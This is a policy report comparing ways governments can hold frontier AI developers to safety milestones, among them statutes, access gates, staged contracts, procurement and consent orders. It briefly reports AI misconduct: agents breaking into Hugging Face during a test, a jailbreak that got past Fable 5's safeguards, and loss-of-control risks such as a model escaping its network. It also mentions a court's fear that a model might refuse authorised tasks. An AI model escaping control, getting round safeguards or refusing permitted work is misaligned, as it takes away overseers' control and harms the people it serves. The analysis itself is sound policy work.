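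Reports can be useful in themselves if they reach someone able to act on them, but they depend on staff who notice problems and speak up. The July bill lets any member of the public report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but it doesn't protect employees who do so from dismissal. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, criticizes this omission, and Americans for Responsible Innovation lists it among its objections in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. An earlier draft of the bill had whistleblower protections, and SB 53 has them. The omission seems easy to fix.

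The EU's law meets the objection most directly, because it requires developers to reduce serious risks as well as write about them. The Commission must decide how much reduction is enough, and a company that disagrees can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

### Preemption of the state dates

A federal law can displace, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. For supporters of statutory dates, this is the largest risk in going to Congress, because the only U.S. dates so far are in state law.

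Attempts to override state AI laws have not yet produced a federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement in which it argued that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued throughout that neither the president nor an agency can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

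Congress has the power to do this. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would have frozen state AI laws for three years. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose the freeze, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that, as written, its preemption made it worse than no law.

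The FRONTIER Act of July was narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The word "new" may not spare laws already in force, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at. Those three laws set all the state dates in the table above. The federal duty to publish a framework would not begin until a year after enactment, so a preemption clause that took effect at once could leave developers with no enforceable date for publishing one in the meantime.

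Technology companies want a single national standard, arguing that fifty sets of rules are costly to follow. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that the burden affects smaller businesses most and that some services might leave difficult states. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general.

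The argument is weaker for frontier safety. Small businesses don't train models with 10²⁶ operations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the three state laws as a common framework. Different deadlines are also easier to reconcile than different product rules. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's limit and California's 15-day limit. Different definitions of an incident would cause more trouble, and a company could fairly ask Congress to set a single definition.

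Trahan's November revision would replace the July clause with what she calls "floor preemption". State laws more protective than the federal one would survive, and weaker ones would be preempted. Jacobs also describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Floor preemption would answer most of the objection, but somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective. That is obvious when one law allows 72 hours and another 15 days, but much less so if a state requires a yearly audit of every large developer while the federal law requires continuous verification of only the very largest. A developer facing a state fine would have good reason to dispute the comparison in court.

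## Third view: no release, training or chips until the milestone is met

A developer that misses a statutory deadline can still release its model and pay the fine later. An access gate removes that option by forbidding the next step until the developer meets the milestone. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the US government to have this kind of power over frontier models, and senators from both parties have been drafting a bill that would grant it. The government has already done something similar without a new law. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's two newest models offline for about eighteen days.

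### The case for gates

A fine comes after the violation, and often after the harm. That is tolerable when the company can pay for the damage, but no fine would make up for an engineered epidemic. A developer also can't recall a model after publishing its weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. Requiring the milestone first gives somebody time to look for the danger while the developer still controls the model. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the cautious official's version of this argument, which is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later.

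Delay also matters a great deal to frontier developers. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would put off training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, a delay he called "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Regulators have used similar pressure in other industries, for example by capping a bank's growth or an aircraft maker's output until the company fixed its controls.

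The delay itself may be useful. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making models behave as people intend.

The delay also harms customers, such as a security team that has to wait for a model it would have used to find flaws in its own software. Gates may also favour established companies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that audits and evaluations before release can make it harder for a startup to enter the frontier tier.

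### What a gate can withhold

| Step withheld | What waiting can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips or cloud computing | A training run too large for the developer's existing hardware | Anything the developer can do with the chips it already has |
| Training | The creation of a dangerous model | Dangers from models that already exist |
| Internal use | Accidents inside the company, and use of the model to build a stronger one | Theft of the model's weights |
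| Public release | Misuse by customers | Everything that happens before release |
| Entry to a market | Misuse by customers in that country | Misuse elsewhere, which can still do harm across the border |

An earlier gate can prevent more, but the official deciding whether the milestone is met has less evidence. Before training there is no model to test, so the milestone has to concern something else, such as whether the developer has secured its computers against theft or whether its previous model behaved well. Most proposals put the gate at public release, when testers have a finished model to test. But a gate at release does not control what a developer does with a model internally, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during one of the company's own tests.

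### When the reviewer is late

A gate needs a rule for what happens if the review isn't finished by the deadline. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would require developers to submit each frontier model before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. Khan points out that CAISI could not block the release whatever it found, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, models could therefore be released without a completed review.

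Suppose the review period is 30 days, and two developers submit models in the same week to an agency with enough testers for one. If developers may release once the period ends, the second can legally release a model on day 31 that nobody in government has examined. If they must wait for the review to finish, the second may lose weeks of sales on a safe model because the agency couldn't hire enough testers.

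When a regulator doesn't act in time, US law blocks the activity in some cases and allows it in others. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, even if the agency misses its own target date. Companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days, after which they may close the deal if officials have done nothing. But officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. An AI review could allow similar extensions, so that a tester who finds something worrying on day 29 has time to investigate. It would also need a limit on extensions, and a rule that the waiting period starts only when the developer has handed over everything the tester needs.

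A larger problem is that some dangers have no agreed test yet. Khan names loss of control, in which a model escapes its developer's direction, and recursive self-improvement. A rule that required models to pass such a test would stop every developer, unless it let them proceed after 30 days regardless, in which case it would stop none. Staffing seems easier to fix. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough that the government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

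### Gates already in use

China has set conditions on the public release of some generative AI services since August 2023. Article 17 of its interim measures on generative AI requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, providers register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers put a sample of at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

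China's Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so such a gate need not halt an industry. But the Chinese system is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because its standard mainly concerns the content of a model's answers, including on politics. Counting forbidden answers is much easier than finding out whether a model would help somebody make a weapon. The measures also do not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

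The European Union lets developers put a model on the market first, and it stays there unrestricted unless officials act. If the Commission later finds it necessary, it can use Article 93 of the AI Act to request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which can offer commitments to reduce the risk. A developer that ignores the request faces the same fines as for breaking its other duties.

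Under US chip controls, the exporter must have a licence before it ships. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered licences to sell some advanced chips to China case by case, on conditions that include testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on volume. The conditions are meant to keep chips away from foreign militaries and leave enough for American buyers, and they don't require the buyer to train its models safely.

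Export controls also don't reach American developers, who need no licence to buy chips at home. Congress could require one and make large purchases depend on, say, a security audit. A developer that failed the audit would still have its existing chips, so the licence would limit its growth more than its current work. Recent policy has focused on exports. The Biden administration wrote a rule that capped chip exports by country and put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Amodei supports three newer bills on chip exports, including one for closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. The Business Times reports that lawmakers are trying to add them to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026.

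### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards that stop it from answering some questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the letter required the company to get US permission before letting any foreign national use either model, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

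The government was worried about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had reported. The government and Anthropic still disagree about how serious it was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

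The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Such notices take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Rozenshtein describes the Fable order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and considers the legal basis at least plausible.

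Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. The export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and Fable's users see its answers but never its weights or source code. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter covered foreigners from every country. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have decided whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

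The order was close to useless as a milestone. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Two weeks later, after Commerce had let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials. The fix was a filter that recognises prompts linked to the jailbreak and sends them to an older model. Anthropic claims the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of test cases, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

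The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity, but none of these promises has a date.

Supporters of gates can take encouragement from how fast Anthropic responded. If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused a polite request, then built a new safeguard in under three weeks once it had lost its product. But the order treated one company differently from its rivals. Anthropic's own tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and both stayed available. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports critics'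 complaints that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but cautioned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms had also helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, for what Anthropic says was thousands of hours in total. Even so, the jailbreak came to light within three days of release. A pre-release check alone would have missed it, so officials also need the power to withdraw approval after release, with a stated test for restoring it.

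### Bills that would let the government stop a model

Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for a law requiring tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under his proposal, the government could block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous, but Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Khan likens the framework Anthropic published alongside the essay to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft.

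The draft bill that Anthropic later gave to members of Congress is narrower than that comparison suggests. According to Baker Botts, the government could halt a model only over a near-term danger on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic (over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

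Under this draft, a model would stay on sale until a judge stopped it, whereas a new type of airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies it. Instead of suspending Fable 5 by letter, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that the jailbreak threatened mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and it would probably have lost if Anthropic's description of the flaw is accurate.

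The correction orders in the revised FRONTIER Act and the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act might be quicker than a lawsuit. But without published texts, it is hard to say how fast officials could act or what they would have to prove.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give the government the stronger power to block the release of certain unsafe models. To challenge a block, the developer would have to sue in federal court, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to bring the case. If the block stayed in force during the lawsuit, even a developer with a good case might lose months, and might well prefer to fix the problem rather than sue.

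The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators had not published a text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Thune and Cruz are Republicans, and their party loses control of the Senate in January, so the terms may change considerably.

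The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. It remains in committee. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that a company would need government authorisation to develop or distribute an advanced model, and further approval to deploy it. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would inspect the models and could order a company to disconnect or disable one. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation, and individuals who broke it recklessly could face up to 20 years in prison.

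The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. A permanent ban has no milestone, so only the bill's authorisation rules for other advanced models resemble a staged schedule. The bill has little chance of becoming law while President Trump can veto it, and companies would probably raise constitutional objections if it passed.

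### The proposals of 30 November

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes in detail the second part of Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, which he published on 30 November. He wants developers to assess risks before each training run, before internal use and before release. The government or a licensed organisation would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. To slow development further, the law could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but Amodei would prefer it to forbid training or deploying models above capability levels set by an agency unless adequate safeguards are in place.

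He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. The agency could extend the period, but if it did nothing the wait would end automatically, so the rule would depend less on a well-staffed agency than an approval requirement would. Narrow exceptions would let the company use the model for safety work during the wait, but somebody would have to check that the work really was for safety.

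Anthropic has begun by making its own training conditional on security progress. It moved the first stage of training for its next flagship model from November to January, and Amodei says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with that progress. He says no incident caused the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, which will recover some of the lost time. The company decides what counts as enough progress, as it did with its pauses in the summer.

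A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a flexible cap on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would move up one tier of capability at a time, and only after proving that it could manage the risks of the next tier. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes it hard to compare companies' scores.

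UA.News notes that OpenAI does not explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that moved up a tier without permission. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki had earlier called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Without such a body, each developer would decide for itself whether it had passed the test for the next tier.

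## Fourth view: pay or contract with developers in stages

A government that buys from or subsidises a developer can write safety milestones into the contract and pay only as the developer meets them. It seldom needs new regulatory power to do this, because no company has a right to a government contract. Federal agencies already attach conditions to grants to states and school districts. Private investors use the same method, as when SoftBank made part of its investment in OpenAI conditional on the company restructuring by the end of 2025.

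### The case for staged payment

With staged payment, unlike with a fine, the agency holds the money at the start. The company has to show that it has earned the next tranche, and if the agency disagrees, the company has to bring a claim.

A contract can also be more specific than a statute. A legislature has to write rules that suit every developer above a threshold, including ones that don't exist yet, while an agency negotiating with one company can name the model, the auditor and the test. Because the company agreed to the terms, it can't easily complain later that they were unreasonable.

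The price of all this is that the contract binds only a company that wants the money.

### How the tools work

Suppose an agency agrees to pay a developer $100 million over two years for a system that finds flaws in government software, on these terms:

| Milestone | Due | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a contract with an external auditor whom the agency accepts | Month 3 | $10 million |
| Give the agency the auditor's first report | Month 9 | $30 million |
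| Fix the serious weaknesses in the report, to the auditor's satisfaction | Month 15 | $40 million |
| Complete the service | Month 24 | $20 million |

The agency also withholds 10% of each payment until the end. Federal construction contracts often include such a holdback so that the builder has a reason to finish the last few jobs. If the developer meets the first two milestones and misses the third, it has received $36 million and the agency still has $64 million.

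A clawback lets the agency recover money it has already paid. The agency might use one to recover the $27 million for the auditor's report if it later found that the developer had given the auditor false information. But the contract has to provide for a clawback, and the agency still has to collect the money from the company, much as it would with a fine. NASA recently cancelled a $73 million Moon lander mission with the contractor Draper after years of delay. It said it could not recover the roughly $43 million it had already paid, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *NASA cancels $73 million moon lander mission with contractor Draper*.

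Termination for default ends the contract and, under the standard federal clause, makes the developer pay the extra cost of hiring a replacement. If a rival charges $75 million for remaining work priced at $60 million in the original contract, the developer owes the $15 million difference. But if a court later decides that the developer was not in default, the agency generally owes it what it would have owed if it had cancelled the contract for its own convenience.

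With a performance bond, a third party, usually an insurer, promises to pay if a company doesn't meet its obligations. US coal mining law allows regulators to release these bonds in stages. A strip-mine operator must post a bond before it gets a permit, and the regulator can release 60% of it once the operator has refilled and regraded the land, and the rest as vegetation returns. A frontier developer could similarly post a bond before releasing a model and have it released in stages as it passed successive audits. An insurer could probably price the risk that a developer fails to hire an auditor, but it would have far more trouble pricing the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

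Staged payment can work even when the company doesn't legally promise results. In a signed agreement under a 2022 space technology programme, NASA and the rocket company ULA promise only "reasonable" efforts. An appendix sets out the schedule and milestones. If ULA makes those efforts and fails, NASA may be unable to sue for breach, but it can still withhold a milestone payment.

### NASA and Rocketplane Kistler

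In August 2006 NASA chose two companies to develop spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station. SpaceX could earn up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to about $207 million. NASA paid only when a company met technical and financial milestones, as Space.com reported in *NASA Gives Rocketplane Kistler Termination Notice*.

The financial milestones also required the companies to raise private money, which gave NASA a second assessment from investors with their own money at stake. Rocketplane planned to raise $416 million in three rounds by February 2008, according to FlightGlobal, and got an initial $40 million from its partners, but then failed to complete the second round. NASA agreed to a new deadline in May 2007, which Rocketplane also missed, along with a design review for its cargo module.

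NASA acted well after the May deadline, according to *Time Runs out for RpK; New COTS Competition Starts Immediately*. On 7 September it gave the 30 days' notice the agreement required, and on 18 October it announced the termination. Satellite Today (2007) reported that $174.7 million was left for a new competition, which means Rocketplane had received about $32 million, or 15% of its award. By then SpaceX had completed six milestones and earned $95 million, according to *Rocketplane Kistler Appeals NASA Decision to Terminate COTS Agreement*.

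NASA used the remaining money to bring in another company, Orbital Sciences. Orbital eventually delivered cargo, though NASA's Office of Inspector General recorded development delays of more than two years. NASA lost some time and a fairly small part of its budget, even though it had extended a struggling company's deadline. It could be firm because it had a second supplier and could recruit a third.

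The schedule protected NASA's money, but it didn't make Rocketplane finish its rocket. That was tolerable because an unfinished rocket posed no danger to the public. A frontier developer that loses a contract over a missed safety milestone, however, still has its model and can sell it to other customers.

### Intel and the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises semiconductor factories in the United States. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion, to be paid as the company met project milestones. Intel received $2.2 billion over the next few months. In February 2025 it said its first Ohio factory, which it had hoped to open in 2025, would not be finished until 2030.

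In August 2025 the Trump administration turned the rest of the award into an investment. The government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, for a stake of about 10%. It paid with the $5.7 billion that Intel had not yet earned under the CHIPS award and $3.2 billion from a separate programme for secure military chips.

| Condition | After August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Project milestones for the remaining CHIPS money | Removed; Intel received the $5.7 billion early |
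| Clawback and profit-sharing terms on the first $2.2 billion | Removed |
| Limits on using the money for dividends and share buybacks | Kept |
| Limits on expanding in certain countries, such as China | Kept |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get shares in return for what would otherwise have been a gift. The deal may be financially good, but it removed the schedule of project milestones, which had lasted about nine months. It also made the government a large shareholder in the company whose progress it was supposed to check, and shareholders don't usually want to announce that their company is behind.

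Intel escaped the milestones by renegotiating its contract with the government, which required no breach, lawsuit or vote in Congress. A safety schedule in a contract would have the same weakness, because the next administration could give up the milestones in exchange for shares or a lower price.

### Federal land and power for data centres

Frontier developers have plenty of money, but they need land, electricity and permits for their data centres, and the federal government has some control over all three. President Biden tried to use that control in an executive order on AI infrastructure, signed on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. He directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each and lease them to companies for large AI data centres, aiming to have them fully running by the end of 2027. The order attached conditions on security, clean power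 and evaluating the national-security implications of models developed there.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before any data centre built under its safety terms could open. His replacement order offers faster permits and financial support for large data centres but omits the safety conditions on models. The government kept the offer of land, and the Energy Department named four sites on 24 July.

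A future administration could restore such terms and release the power in stages. For example, a site with 1,000 megawatts could supply 250 at the start and another 250 each time an auditor confirmed that the developer had met a security milestone. The developer would have a strong reason to keep going, because it can't move a half-built data centre. But an official might hesitate to leave a building worth billions of dollars short of electricity because of a late audit.

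The lease would also need to bind the company training the model. That developer often rents its computers from a cloud provider, which may itself rent the building from someone else. If only the building's owner signs the lease, its conditions don't bind the developer. Developers can also build on private land, so complying with the conditions has to cost them less than the federal site is worth to them.

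### How much developers need public money

Rocketplane depended on raising money, and NASA's award was meant to cover a large part of its planned spending. Frontier developers depend much less on government money. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. By February 2026 Anthropic reported annualized revenue of about $14 billion, so the agreement was worth less than 1% of its sales, and its revenue has grown substantially since. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement.

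Some public contracts pay developers too little for a threat to withhold payment to have much effect. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1.

Developers accept such terms because they want the government as a customer for other reasons, such as its reputation with cautious buyers like banks and hospitals. An agency could use that interest to get a security audit of the product it is buying, but it would find it much harder to change how the developer trains its other models. For instance, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national-security customers. A milestone written for Claude Gov would not cover the public version unless the contract included it.

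Agencies also tend to buy AI as a subscription, paying as they use it, so they have no unfinished factory or large final instalment to hold back payment on. Their main threat is to stop buying, which they can carry out only if they have another supplier ready.

Another Trump order, of July 2025, set a precedent for putting rules about a model's behaviour into these contracts. It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. An administration could use the same clause for a missed audit without a new law, though the penalty would be modest for a large developer.

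### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its buying power, with a deadline and a severe consequence, to try to get the developer to remove safety limits.

The Pentagon's terms for using Claude had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two because it did not think Claude was safe for either purpose. It had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

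On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

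Losing the Pentagon agreement was a small part of the damage to Anthropic, because Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic gave evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government therefore had far more leverage through other companies' purchases than through its own, but Anthropic still did not sign.

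The case has produced two rulings under two different procurement laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing and exceeded its powers under the first of these laws. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that each ground would have been enough on its own. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not impose sweeping penalties on a company for disagreeing with it in public.

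On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department, but doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

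Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

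If the September ruling stands, a developer that builds strict limits into its models may risk its defence business. That could make it harder to use contracts to encourage such limits. A developer's published framework might require a safeguard that the developer would have to remove to satisfy the Pentagon.

The two sides' positions may have been reconcilable. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). How much those clauses restrict the Pentagon depends on their exact wording and on who decides whether it has broken them.

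The Pentagon also took a long time to leave a supplier it had come to rely on. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September, more than six months after the ban, it was still moving classified work to other models and expected to finish by October. An agency that wanted to drop a developer over a missed safety milestone would face the same problem, and might decide to wait for the audit instead.

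Congress could make procurement a steadier tool by setting safety milestones that every federal AI contract must include, and by barring agencies from demanding that developers remove safeguards in their published frameworks. The Pentagon would presumably object to the second rule, since that rule would give suppliers some control over military use. Without legislation, each administration can largely choose which safeguards to reward or penalise through its contracts.

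## Fifth view: bind each company through its own order or settlement

A government can also get a developer to accept a schedule by offering to end a lawsuit, drop a prosecution or let a deal go ahead. The developer agrees to terms that apply only to it, and officials can enforce those terms for years. California and Delaware made such an agreement with OpenAI in October 2025, when the company needed them not to oppose its restructuring.

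### Why deal with companies one at a time

Like a contract, an order for one company can be far more exact than a statute. For example, it could require OpenAI to disconnect its test network from the internet by 1 March and to have an outside firm try to break out of that network by 1 June.

An order also makes a breach easier to prove. The regulator only has to show that the company didn't do what the order required, whereas without an order it usually has to show that the company acted unreasonably or misled people. But the terms have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" data-security programme, because the judges thought the order gave a court no clear standard to enforce.

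Officials can use existing laws on fraud, consumer protection or charities, so they don't have to wait for Congress or worry about a veto. Companies often settle because doing so ends the case at a known cost and, outside criminal law, seldom requires them to admit wrongdoing.

### Four kinds of order

| Instrument | How it begins | Who monitors | What a breach triggers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
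| Court consent decree | A government sues, the two sides settle, and a judge approves the terms | The government, often with an independent monitor | Stipulated penalties (sums fixed in advance), then contempt of court | On a set date, or when the judge accepts that the company has complied |
| FTC consent order | The FTC investigates and the company settles; the commissioners vote | FTC staff, often with an outside assessor | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate, with each day of a continuing breach counted separately | Usually after 20 years, unless the commissioners end it sooner |
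| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors file a criminal charge and agree to suspend it | Prosecutors, sometimes with an independent monitor | Prosecution on the original charge, using facts the company has admitted | Prosecutors drop the charge after a set term, often three years |
| EU binding commitments | A developer offers commitments during talks with the Commission, which makes them binding | The Commission's AI Office | Probably the AI Act's usual fines for developers | As the Commission's decision provides |

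Volkswagen's 2016 consent decree over cheating on diesel emissions tests had an unusually clear stipulated penalty. The company had to buy back or fix 85% of the affected 2-litre cars by June 2019. It would owe $85 million for each percentage point it fell short, so nobody would have to argue about how much pollution each point represented.

Other decrees set a daily penalty that rises as the delay grows. If a developer owed $50,000 a day for the first 30 days and $100,000 a day after that, an audit 60 days late would cost it $4.5 million. If the company still refused, the judge could hold it in contempt and impose further fines until it complied. To change the terms over the government's objection, the company would generally have to show the judge that the facts or the law had changed significantly.

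At the 2025 rate, a company that hired an auditor 60 days later than an FTC order required could owe about $3.2 million. The largest penalty so far is the $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay in 2019 for violating its 2012 privacy order. Outside assessors had reviewed Facebook's privacy programme every two years under that order, but the FTC opened its investigation only after newspapers reported that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data.

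A deferred prosecution agreement requires a crime, so it is a poor fit for most safety failures. This is because the main federal hacking law covers people who intentionally break into computers, and a developer whose model does so during a test usually didn't intend it. Prosecutors would have an easier case against a company that lied to officials or investors about its safeguards.

Under Article 93(3) of the EU AI Act, if the developer of a model with systemic risk offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure that the Commission "requested" under Article 93, but its list of grounds does not include breaking commitments that a company volunteered, as the list in EU competition law does. The Commission could argue that breaking a binding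 commitment also breaks the developer's general duty to reduce serious risks. It might well win, but the developer could contest the argument.

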